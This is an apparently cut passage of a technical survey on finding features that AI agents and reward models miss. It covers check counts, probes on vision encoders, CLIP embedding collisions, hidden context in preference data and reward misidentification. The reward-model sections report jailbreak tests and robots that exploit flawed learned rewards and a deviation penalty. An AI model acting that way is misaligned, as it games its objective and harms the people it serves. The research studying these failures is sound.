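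Some of these figures are probably too low for ordinary users. Programs gave the answers in Basich and colleagues' campus experiment and the 500 labels in the simulator experiment. The novices who taught features by trace first watched a video, read a manual and gave ten practice traces, so their first real feature took twenty traces, including the practice ones.

The table has no row for checking because the researchers mostly did the checking without people. Bobu and colleagues could compare each learned feature with its true formula, but anyone who already had the formula would not need to teach the feature. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to judge the repaired agent's behaviour, which may take more effort than the teaching did.

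### How many checks it takes to call a state safe

Good outcomes alone never prove a description safe, but designers can calculate how many checks would probably expose errors of a given frequency. Suppose the agent's action would be wrong in a fraction q of the real situations behind a description. A randomly chosen situation turns out fine with probability 1 − q, and n independent ones all turn out fine with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that probability has to fall to 0.05, which takes

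n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

checks, rounded up. This gives 29 checks for q = 10% and 299 for q = 1%. When q is small, n is close to 3/q, so tolerating a tenth as many errors takes about ten times as many checks.

After 299 clean checks, the probability that the state is safe still depends on how common such blind spots are, so it is not necessarily 95%. If 20% of descriptions hide an error that shows up in 1% of checks and the rest hide none, 299 clean checks lower the chance that this description hides one from 20% to about 1.2%. Errors rarer than 1% could still be there.

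The figure of 299 also assumes random sampling, perfect answers and a single state. Relaxing any of these can change it a great deal:

| Conditions, with q = 1% | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| Random sampling, perfect answers, one state | 299 |
| The sample contains the bad case a tenth as often as real life does | 2,995 |
| The person overlooks one bad case in five | 373 |
| The person wrongly objects to 5% of good cases | About 6,200 |
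| 1,000 states, with at most a 5% chance of missing any bad one | 986 per state |

**Biased sampling.** If experts' demonstrations never contain the bad case, no number of checks on them will find it. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' Catcher game, demonstrations gave much worse maps than random states even for descriptions that already had labels (an F1 of 0.487 against 0.997 when the agent compared its actions with a strict oracle's). Failure to generalise to new descriptions was therefore not the only problem. Repetitive samples also add little, so checking 299 video frames from one drive down one street is little better than making a single check. Bias can also help. A tester who puts an ambulance in a tenth of the scenes needs only 29 checks, but must first suspect that ambulances are a problem.

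False objections are a much bigger problem than missed failures. A person who overlooks one bad case in five only lowers the rate of visible failures from 1% to 0.8%. But if the person wrongly objects to 5% of good cases, a perfectly safe state will draw about 15 objections in 299 checks, so a single objection no longer proves that the state is unsafe. The checker then has to distinguish the safe state's 5% objection rate from the 5.95% rate of a state that fails 1% of the time, which takes about 6,200 checks with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

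Replaying the disputed cases takes far fewer questions. If the person sees each disputed case twice more, and an objection counts only if they repeat it both times, random slips will cause a false alarm in about 4% of runs of 299 cases. Each run takes about 329 questions, including the replays. This works only if the mistaken objections are independent slips, because someone who misunderstands the task will object every time.

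**Many states.** With 1,000 descriptions to clear, 299 checks each would miss some bad ones. Keeping the risk of missing any of them to 5% takes 986 checks per description, or 986,000 in total. Pooling the descriptions and drawing 299 situations from the whole pool saves nearly all of this work but gives a weaker guarantee. If the agent always fails in one of 1,000 equally common descriptions, the pooled error rate is only 0.1%, and 299 checks would miss it 74% of the time. This is why the maps of likely blind spots depend so heavily on errors that correlate with something the agent can see.

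### Spending a budget on candidate features

Checks can show that a feature is missing, but someone then has to obtain it, and measurements also cost money. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a budgeting problem in their work on exploratory machine learning. In their example of clinics without CT scanners, lung cancer is a hidden class, a category present in the data but absent from the labels. The learner has K unmeasured candidate features and can afford B measurements, each of one feature on one training example.

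As Zhang and colleagues advise, the learner should first collect more data and try other algorithms, and suspect a hidden class only if performance stays poor.

The next step is to train a classifier that may decline to answer. It loses 1 point for a wrong answer, θ points for declining and nothing for a right answer. If its best guess is right with probability p, answering loses 1 − p points on average, so it should decline whenever p is below 1 − θ. With θ = 0.2, it declines when it is less than 80% sure. The researchers tune this first classifier so that the answers it gives are 95% accurate. If it can reach that standard only by declining too many cases, they start looking for a new feature. Some of the declined cases may still belong to known classes that the existing features cannot separate.

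The learner measures each candidate feature on some training examples, trains a new classifier with it, and keeps the candidate whose classifier has the lowest loss. The simplest plan splits the budget of B measurements equally among the K candidates. A better one, median elimination, works in rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each. With eight candidates and 1,440 measurements, there are three rounds of 480. Each of the eight candidates gets 60 measurements in the first round, each of the remaining four gets 120 in the second, and each of the last two gets 240 in the third. The winner has then been measured on 420 examples, compared with 180 under the equal split, and the final classifier can train on all of them.

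The old classifier still handles the cases it can classify with high confidence. The new one handles the rest, so only those patients would need a scan. Cases that the new classifier also leaves unclassified are the likely members of the hidden class.

Zhang and colleagues prove that when a budget of B questions is split equally among K candidates, the loss exceeds the lowest achievable with the best candidate by at most a term proportional to √(K/B), plus a fixed error due to the type of classifier. If the learner knew the best candidate from the start, that term would be proportional to 1/√B. With nine candidates, not knowing which is best therefore triples the term, and offsetting the increase takes nine times the budget. Under further assumptions, median elimination can reduce the factor √K to √(log K).

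The theorem measures loss against the recorded labels, which are wrong for every hidden case. It therefore does not guarantee that the learner finds the hidden class, and it does not cover features missing from the list. The method also works only if the wrong labels are inconsistent. In the experiments, hidden cases received one of the known labels at random, which produced the low confidence that the method relies on. If every clinic recorded lung cancer as pneumonia, a classifier could learn to label those cases pneumonia with full confidence.

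The main experiment used images of handwritten digits described by six sets of measurements. The learner started with one set and could request the other five for individual examples. With 600 training examples, there were 3,000 possible requests, so a budget of 10% allowed 300 and a budget of 30% allowed 900.

| Starting measurements | Accuracy with no purchase | 10% budget | 30% budget | Picked one of the two best (30% budget) |
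|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile correlations | 93.4% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 44% |
| Karhunen-Loève coefficients | 86.9% | 85.9% | 88.2% | 56% |
| Zernike moments | 73.8% | 76.2% | 86.3% | 86% |
| Fourier coefficients | 68.7% | 75.9% | 89.4% | 92% |
| Morphological features | 57.5% | 71.1% | 87.0% | 90% |

Acquiring features helped a lot when the starting measurements were poor and not at all when they were already good. In the top row, the learner's choice was hardly better than a random pick, which would be one of the two best 40% of the time. Keeping the old classifier prevented a large drop in accuracy in that row. Without it, accuracy at the 10% budget would have been 71.8%.

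In a second experiment, the learner had data from one body sensor, with jogging recorded as walking or running, and could acquire readings from eight other sensors. For eight of the nine starting sensors, it chose one of the two most useful sensors to add. For the ninth, its choice allowed an accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 93.6% for the best choice.

These experiments assigned every measurement the same cost, although a CT scan costs far more than a temperature reading. Zhang and colleagues leave unequal costs to future work and expect more informative features to cost more.

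### When the robot runs out of useful questions

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) gives a stopping rule for a robot that asks preference questions. The robot scores each possible question by the information it expects to gain minus a penalty for asking, which may reflect the time an answer takes or how many similar questions the person has already seen. It asks the highest-scoring question and stops when even that score is negative. The designer has to decide how many bits of information justify the effort of answering. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so if the designer sets the penalty at 0.1 bits, the robot stops once it expects less than 0.1 bits from every question.

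The rule is sensible for learning weights, but meeting it doesn't show that the robot's features are complete. Questions about trajectories that look alike to the robot have an expected gain of zero, so it can stop asking while it still carries coffee over laptops. Before it stops looking for missing features, it should also confirm that situational confidence is high on recent input, that answers about the same state don't conflict more than expected from noise, and that random checks have found no failures at the rate its designers care about.

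### Checking the repair

After finding a new feature, the agent should first check whether it resolves the original contradiction. The push that made no sense should now have a high β, or the approvals and refusals that clashed should fall into separate groups. A feature that fails this test can be ruled out, but passing is weak evidence if the agent used the same data to find the feature or set its weight. If 20 useless candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass 64% of the time.

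The second test therefore needs new contrast pairs that were not used in training. Each pair contains two situations that the old representation merged but people judge differently, and the test checks whether the agent now treats both correctly. By the earlier formula, if the repaired agent still failed on 10% of such pairs, testing 29 of them would reveal at least one failure with 95% probability. That requires 58 human judgements, two per pair, so checking a feature can take more answers than the ten traces used to teach it.

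Even fresh pairs can mislead if the new feature always occurs together with something else. The third test pulls the two apart. Suppose a car has supposedly learned to detect ambulances, but may have learned to detect large white vehicles:

| Vehicle behind the car | Right action | If it detects ambulances | If it detects large white vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large white ambulance | Pull over | Pull over | Pull over |
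| Large white delivery van | Drive on | Drive on | Pull over |
| Small yellow ambulance | Pull over | Pull over | Drive on |
| Small blue car | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |

Only the two middle scenes reveal the difference, and ordinary traffic may contain few of either, so a tester has to stage or search for them. Bobu and colleagues ran this kind of test by moving the laptop after the lesson, which would expose a network that had learned a place on the table instead of the laptop.

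A correct feature can also be too narrow. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* tested Peng and colleagues' method, which only adds features, in a simple navigation game. The method scored a perfect 1.00 when the only fault was a missing feature, but 0.59 when the robot had to broaden a feature it already had. Tests of a robot that has learned to avoid laptops should therefore also include a phone and a calculator. The agent should also repeat some tasks it handled well before the repair, since adding a feature can change the weights on existing features.

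### When it is cheaper to keep asking for help

Some features aren't worth learning. Learning a feature is worthwhile only if the number of future situations where it matters exceeds L / (p × s), where L is the total effort of locating, teaching and checking the feature, p is the chance that the lesson works, and s is the effort saved in each of those situations if it does.

In the ambulance example, asking for help whenever a large white vehicle was behind the car cost an average of 0.20 per encounter, while a car that could reliably detect ambulances would incur no cost. If learning the feature costs 1,000 and is certain to work, it breaks even after 5,000 encounters, or after 10,000 if it has an even chance of failing. Without the white-vehicle clue, the car's best policy was never to ask, which cost 1.00 per encounter, so learning the feature reliably would break even after 1,000. A good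 clue about when to ask therefore makes it reasonable to put off learning the feature for longer. Sharing the feature makes learning it worthwhile sooner, because 1,000 cars together reach 5,000 encounters after five each.

Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, study the same trade-off for skills. Their robot can do a task itself at a cost of 10, hand it to a person at 80, ask how the person wants it done at 20, or ask for a lesson. A lesson serves all similar tasks that come later, while handing over a task serves only that one, and the planner looks for the cheapest combination. A lesson plus one question about preferences saves 70 on each later task, so the price of the lesson determines how often a task must recur. In simulations with 15 objects to deliver, the results were:

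| Price of a lesson | Similar tasks needed to justify it | Tasks given to the person | Total cost | Total cost if the robot learns everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 (break-even) | 2.4 | 631 | 631 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.8 | 840 | 974 |
| 200 | 4 | 13.2 | 1,158 | 1,661 |

The planner also avoided asking questions whose answers it would not use. On a real conveyor belt with 20 objects, it asked about preferences 1.5 times on average, while a competing method asked 14 times, often just before giving the object to the person anyway.

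Lessons can fail, so the planner estimates p, the probability that a lesson succeeds. The estimate starts at 1/2, as if one lesson had succeeded and one had failed, and three failed lessons lower it to 1/5. In one simulation, the mugs were too wide for the robot's gripper. The planner learned to leave them to the person, which reduced the total cost from 1,940 to 1,722 at the middle price. Similarly, if the agent's sensors cannot register a feature, p is zero, and the only choices are a new sensor or permanent help.

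The researchers assumed these costs rather than measuring people's effort. The planner also needs the list of upcoming tasks in advance, but an agent with a missing feature seldom has information about how often the situation will recur. Asking also works only if someone can answer in time. A person supervising many cars might not be able to when an ambulance is already behind one of them.

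## Finding distinctions a neural network has discarded

When features are written by hand, comparing a few numbers shows whether two situations get the same description. A neural network turns a camera image into hundreds or thousands of numbers that nobody chose, and two real images almost never produce exactly the same ones. Whether an agent can tell an ambulance from a delivery van therefore depends on how far apart their descriptions are, how much those descriptions vary for other reasons, and whether the rest of the network can use the difference.

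Exact collisions still occur. CLIP, a widely used pair of networks that OpenAI published in 2021, converts images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings, and is trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. It accepts only the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a caption. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared 22,000 captions, averaging 150 words, with altered versions. In 43% of the pairs, the alteration came after the cut-off, so CLIP gave both versions exactly the same score.

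### When two descriptions are nearly the same

More often, the descriptions differ slightly. Suppose the descriptions of two situations are centred a distance d apart, and changes in lighting, viewpoint and so on scatter each along the line between them with standard deviation σ. If the scatter follows a bell curve and both situations are equally common, the best rule for telling them apart puts a cut-off halfway between the centres. It is right 50% of the time when d = 0, 69% when d = σ, 84% when d = 2σ and 98% when d = 4σ. States are near-aliased when d is small compared with σ. More training can help the agent find the best cut-off, but it can't raise these percentages unless it also changes the encoder, the part of the network that produces the description.

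A small distance between two embeddings is, alone, weak evidence that the network has discarded the difference between the inputs. Researchers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If an embedding has 100 numbers, each +1 or −1, and one of them records whether a dog faces left or right, two images whose embeddings differ only in that number have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A later layer that uses that number could still tell which way the dog faces in every case, while one that compares whole embeddings would treat the images as almost identical.

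### Testing a frozen network with a probe

An engineer can test whether information is absent from a network or present but unused by freezing the network and training a probe on its internal output. A probe is a small classifier, trained here to predict the distinction in question. The engineer labels examples from both sides of the distinction, trains the probe on some and tests it on the rest.

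*Sophon* (2026) used this test on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that answers questions about images. Probes on its frozen image encoder recovered spatial information with 85–97% accuracy, but the full model answered only about 50% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning raised the full model's accuracy by about 35 points, far more than it improved the probes. The encoder had kept the spatial features, but the full model had not been using them. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in three models that misreported the positions of points on charts. Probes recovered the positions with 100% accuracy from the image encoders, but less accurately from the language layers. In *Grid2Matrix* (2026), the encoders of two newer models retained much of the layout of grids that the full models failed to copy out.

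A language model doesn't automatically use everything its image encoder supplies. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) tracked a language model during training with a frozen encoder. The encoder supplied layout information from the first step, but the model's use of it rose only gradually. When a probe succeeds, the remedy is therefore to train the later layers or to give the agent the probe's output as a new feature.

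A successful probe may have learned the wrong thing, such as darkness if all the ambulance photos were taken at night. A probe can also score well by luck. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests 14 frozen encoders and retrains each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to guard against this. It marks only scores that beat 95% of the shuffled ones. About one useless probe in 20 would still pass, and the paper doesn't correct for the number of tests.

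A probe's failure is harder to interpret. Many probes first average the encoder's output over all parts of the image, which can wipe out a small detail. In one test in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026), such probes did better than chance (25%) but scored about 35 points below a probe that learned which parts to concentrate on. The choice of layer also matters, because a probe on the last layer alone could miss a distinction that an earlier layer still carries. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports that CLIP's early layers mainly encode colours and simple patterns, its middle layers objects and its later layers whole scenes. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* compared networks with human judgments of shapes and found the best match in the final layer of every convolutional network tested, but in the middle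 layers of vision transformers trained on images with text.

A probe's failure to find a distinction is more convincing evidence that the network discarded it if the same probe works on other inputs. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) identified 83 images, out of 200, that had little effect on a model's answers. Probes on the encoders of six models were less accurate on these images than on a matched set of others, where they reached accuracies of 0.86–0.91. A more flexible probe improved accuracy by at most 0.02, so the encoders probably supplied less information about the 83 images. Only identical encoder outputs would prove that there was no information left to recover.

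The full model's answers also can't establish whether the encoder discarded a distinction. On BLINK, a benchmark of visual questions, *Sophon* found that the full model did better than the probes because it could combine the encoder's output with knowledge of what scenes usually contain. So a model that answers correctly in typical scenes may still lack the feature it needs in an unusual one.

### Searching for inputs that an encoder confuses

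Probes can test only distinctions that somebody has already thought of. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, look for unsuspected ones with a second encoder. If two sentences mean different things but get nearly the same embedding, at least one of the embeddings must be wrong. Their program works in three steps:

1. It compares every pair of sentences in a large collection. Among the pairs with a similarity below 0.7 under a second text encoder, it keeps the 150 that are most similar under CLIP. One such pair might be "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups".
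2. A language model looks for patterns in these pairs and describes them in words.
3. The language model writes new pairs that fit each description, and the program checks whether CLIP confuses those too.

With GPT-4, the program found 14 patterns, including negation, quantities and spatial relations. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs had a CLIP similarity above 0.88, a level at which image generators tended to produce indistinguishable pictures. Five image generators made mistakes on 80.0% of the new pairs, compared with 20.5% for a baseline. Language models not given the confused pairs named only two of the 14 patterns, so most of the discoveries depended on the search. The collection of sentences limits what the search can find. It found differences in time in only one of the two collections, and differences in number only in the other.

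*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applied the same idea to images, using DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, as the second encoder. It kept pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 under CLIP and below 0.6 under DINOv2. The researchers inspected the pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. These questions form the MMVP benchmark, where a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing scores 25%. All the 2023 models tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would be about 92% of the pairs if their mistakes were independent.

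Larger versions of CLIP helped only a little. The researchers sorted the differences into nine kinds and tested ten CLIP-type models on 15 pairs of each. The original scored 19.3%, and the largest, with almost 12 times as many parameters, scored 33.3%. A model one-fifth the size of the largest did better, at 39.3%. The researchers concluded that scaling solved only two of the nine kinds, colour and the state of an object. But *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single run's score on one kind, because each pair changes that score by 6.67 points.

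The evidence that the encoder causes the language model's mistakes is weaker. Two models that use CLIP tended to fail on the same kinds of difference as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. However, the search compares one summary embedding per image, while a model such as LLaVA receives separate embeddings for many parts of the image, which may retain details missing from the summary. Replacing some of LLaVA's CLIP features with DINOv2 features improved its visual answers but made it worse at following instructions. Alternating the two encoders' outputs improved the answers without that loss. These results are better evidence against CLIP than the correlation, but DINOv2's features might just be easier for the language model to use. Probes on the separate CLIP embeddings could test whether the details are missing or only harder to use.

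Newer models do better on MMVP. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, report accuracies between 51.5% and 69.4% for versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained by different methods. Such scores are comparable with those from 2024 only if both count pairs, since guessing gets half of the individual questions right. On a different test of fine visual perception, *HumanSightBench* (2026), the strongest models have improved quickly but unevenly:

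| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Basic recognition | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Mirror perception | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Contour recognition | 24.6% | 68.9% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |

A model can score high on MMVP even if its encoder has collisions, because the benchmark consists of pairs that one CLIP model confused, and another encoder may confuse different pairs. Anyone building a robot's controls on a frozen image encoder would therefore have to repeat the search with that encoder, preferably on images from the robot's own cameras.

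### Synthesising inputs that a network treats alike

A search can find only collisions between inputs in its collection, but researchers can also create collisions. In colour science, metamers are different mixtures of wavelengths that look the same to people, because the eye has only three types of colour sensor. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activity at a chosen stage in response to a photo, then repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Later stages depend only on that activity, so they matched too. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activity matched the photo's much more closely than the activity of random pairs of images matched, and if the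 network gave it the same label as the photo.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For ten standard image networks, people's accuracy fell on metamers from later stages and was close to chance for the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks classified the metamers as well as they did the original photos. Results were similar for image networks trained without labels and for speech networks, where people had to identify a word from a list of 793. This is excessive invariance, in which a network does not respond to changes that people consider essential. Adversarial examples exploit the opposite, better-known weakness, in which a change too small for people to notice alters the network's output.

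Training networks on adversarial examples made their metamers significantly easier for people to recognise, but metamers from late stages remained harder to recognise than natural images. Among 25 networks trained this way, a network's resistance to adversarial examples did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised its metamers (ρ = 0.31, p = 0.099).

These results show that the networks discard a great deal, but not that they discard anything a particular agent needs. A delivery robot will never encounter an image of noise that its network classifies as a dog, so this confusion does it no harm. A more relevant test would start with a photo of a delivery van and measure how little it has to change for the network to confuse it with an ambulance.

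Feather and colleagues found that when other networks failed to recognise a network's metamers, people usually failed too. Many of the invariances were therefore specific to one network, and a second encoder could expose them.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, work in the other direction and measure which changes people fail to notice. Their program alters a photo along directions taken from a network's features. Participants briefly see both photos, then say which one a third image matches. The program uses their answers to find the smallest change they can detect. People were less sensitive to changes in features from the network's early layers than from its late ones. Changes of equal size in a representation can therefore look very different to people, so any single similarity threshold is a crude test for near-aliasing. However, the experiment measures which differences people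 can see, and they may not care about all of them.

### Training encoders on human judgments of similarity

Instead of repairing collisions one at a time, researchers can train the encoder so that its distances match people's judgments. For robots, *SIRL* does this with its questions about which two of three trajectories are most alike. If a person groups A with B and leaves out C, the loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0),

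plus the same term with A and B swapped. Here d is the squared distance between two representations and α is a margin. Suppose α = 1, B is at a distance of 0.5 from A, and C is nearly aliased with A at 0.2. The first term is then 1.3, and it reaches zero only when C is at least 1 further from A than B is.

In simulations with a robot arm, each trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers and the simulated person cared about four features. An encoder trained on 100 similarity answers was no better than an untrained one for learning rewards, but one trained on 1,000 beat all the alternatives. Ten people then gave 100 answers each in a version with two features. Linear probes recovered those features about twice as well from the trained encoder as from an untrained one (p < 0.0001). Rewards learned from each person's preferences were also more accurate (p = 0.0246), even when the encoder was trained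 without that person's similarity answers (p = 0.0427). The gains were much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to weigh the two features against each other, and the researchers had told participants beforehand which features mattered.

A general-purpose image encoder needs more than a thousand human answers. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) use a teacher model to generate more. They fit a linear adjustment to a large encoder's output so that it predicts which of three objects people will pick as the odd one out. This teacher then makes the same choice for huge numbers of ordinary photos, and other encoders are trained on its choices. According to the journal version, the original human data consisted of 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 images.

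The researchers tested the encoders on new judgments from 473 people. The table shows how often the encoders picked the same image as most people did, where guessing would score 33%:

| Images compared | Before training | After training | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

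The encoders also became more useful for other tasks. When they learned categories from one labelled example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On photos chosen because they mislead image classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

This training can strengthen distinctions that an encoder represents weakly, but it has two limits for restoring missing ones. First, the teacher's linear adjustment can stretch or shrink differences in its encoder's output but can't recreate one the encoder has lost, so the teacher can't pass it on. Second, the question concerns similarity in general. Training moved images of the same basic category closer together, which could make an ambulance harder to tell from other vans. Results on images from the same category improved, which suggests that fine distinctions did not suffer overall, but a particular one could still have been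 lost. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore context and that judgments may vary between people and cultures.

### Which steps scale

Comparing embeddings takes little compute and no human labels, so computers can search all of the about 500 billion pairs that a million images form. Language models can then describe the patterns among the confused pairs. It is harder to find the distinctions that the search misses. If both encoders shrink their input images, an ambulance's flashing light may disappear from both. Even if the second encoder encodes the light, the two images may be so alike otherwise that their similarity stays above 0.6, and the search would discard the pair.

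Existing human judgments can help find discarded distinctions without needing a second encoder that preserves them. Suppose people have approved a robot's action in 500 recorded scenes and refused it in another 500. Pairing each approved scene with each refused one gives 250,000 pairs, which a program can rank by similarity under the robot's own encoder. The most similar pairs are candidate contrast pairs. A person would then need to look at only the top few dozen to rule out mistaken judgments and say what separates the scenes. But the method can't find a distinction that affected none of the 1,000 judgments.

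Probes need more human work, because someone has to name the distinction and label examples of it. They are most useful after a search has found a candidate, when the engineer has to decide whether to retrain the later layers or replace the encoder. People also have to decide whether the distinction matters. One encoder may represent the direction a dog is facing while another does not, but only a person can judge whether that direction should change what a robot does.

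## Finding considerations that learned reward models leave out

A reward model is a neural network that scores outputs, such as a chatbot's answers or a robot's movements. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of outputs. If a person chose answer a over answer b, training adjusts the scores to make that choice more probable under the Boltzmann model with β = 1. Reinforcement learning then changes the chatbot or robot so that its outputs score higher. Nobody lists the features, because the network forms its own. It can still lack something people care about, and the distinction can get lost in three places:

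| Where it gets lost | Example | How to find the loss | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | The data don't record a rater's income | Look for conflicting choices between similar answers | Record the missing information |
| The encoder | Two different captions get the same embedding | Probe the encoder's output | Retrain or replace the encoder |
| The training data | In every example, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front | Check which differences the pairs contain, and what behaviour scores highest | Collect pairs that differ in this respect |

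### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. This can include who the rater is, what instructions they received or the day of the week.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to pick a lock, and raters compare three possible answers in pairs. Sixty percent of the raters judge by helpfulness and 40 percent by safety. Each group is perfectly consistent, and every pair appears equally often.

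| Answer | Rank by helpfulness | Rank by safety | Comparisons won | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 3 | 60% | 0 |
| How locks work, plus advice to call a locksmith | 2 | 1 | 70% | 0.31 |
| Bare refusal | 3 | 2 | 20% | −1.24 |

The last column gives the scores that best fit these choices under the Boltzmann model, with the first score set to 0 because only differences between scores matter. The resulting order matches neither group's ranking. The locksmith answer scores highest, although 60% of raters choose the full instructions over it. The full instructions score above the refusal, although safety raters rank them last. More comparisons of the same kind would not change these scores.

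Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the order of the learned scores always follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by the average share of comparisons they win. The rule doesn't account for how much each choice matters to the person making it. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns mostly from high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and -1 point to each of the others. Its average value is 1.2 points, but it loses 80% of its comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons alone.

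### Predicting a distribution of scores

Their remedy is to have the network predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, the categorical model, assigns a probability to each score on a fixed list. The spread represents disagreement due to hidden context, so it can remain even with unlimited data.

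In the lock example, suppose a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. The full instructions have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.98. The locksmith answer has a mean of 1.4 and the refusal 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.49. The larger standard deviation shows that raters disagree most about the full instructions. The share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, r², is 0.28, so hidden context accounts for the other 72%. A trained model might not recover these figures exactly, because the formula treats the two scores as independent even though the same person judges both answers.

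Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Raters judged half of its comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model's input does not include which criterion they used. With the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. With the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The method therefore detected the hidden context with both models, since r² was lowest for the combined data. However, r² was 0.53 both for the combined data with the first model and for the harmlessness data alone with the second, so no fixed threshold would work for both models, and a designer needs a comparable dataset as a baseline.

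The researchers also used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions rank answers by the 1st percentile of the predicted scores instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
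| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Caution helped because jailbroken answers tend to score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. Without caution, the new models did worse than the standard one. The method also doesn't identify the hidden context, so someone still has to read the answers with the widest spread of scores and work out why people disagree about them.

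### Accurate predictions from the wrong features

A reward model can also predict people's choices well while relying on features they don't care about. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks. They generated 52,326 comparisons for each task from a known true reward instead of asking people.

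| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so its signed position relative to the mouth predicted the choices about as well as its distance did. The reward model relied on the signed position. A robot trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the mouth and sometimes continued behind the person's head. Under the learned reward, this robot scored an average of 277 points, while a robot trained on the true reward scored only 124. The problem was therefore the learned reward rather than the robot's training.

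The new comparisons couldn't reveal the error because they contained the same kinds of movement as the training data. Including a few movements that end behind the head could have revealed it. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for straying from the training data, but it learned to exploit the penalty and performed even worse.

Another feeding test removed information about the food from the reward model's input. The robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0% because it spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. The reward model had put weight on a joint angle and other measurements unrelated to the true reward. Yet a robot with the same restricted input succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward. An input can therefore contain enough information for a robot to do a task without containing enough for a reward model to learn what people want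 from the robot.

The itch-scratching reward model failed for a different reason, since its input contained everything needed to recognise a scratch. A scratch requires touching the right spot, moving far enough from the previous contact and not pressing too hard. More data and a larger network did not help, but performance rose sharply when the researchers added a feature recording whether a scratch had occurred. This supports teaching important features separately instead of relying on a network to learn them from choices.

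Removing irrelevant measurements greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, where the reward model needed the misleading measurement. *Masked IRL* (2025) automates this removal by having a language model mark which measurements matter for a spoken or written instruction. In simulations with five possible features, this matched or beat a reward model that received the instruction as extra input. The method only removes measurements, so it can't supply a missing one.

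### Naming the criteria in preference data

To find out what a reward model might learn from a dataset, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extract the criteria without listing candidates first. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input from a small number of learned features:

1. They convert both answers in each pair to embeddings and subtract one from the other.
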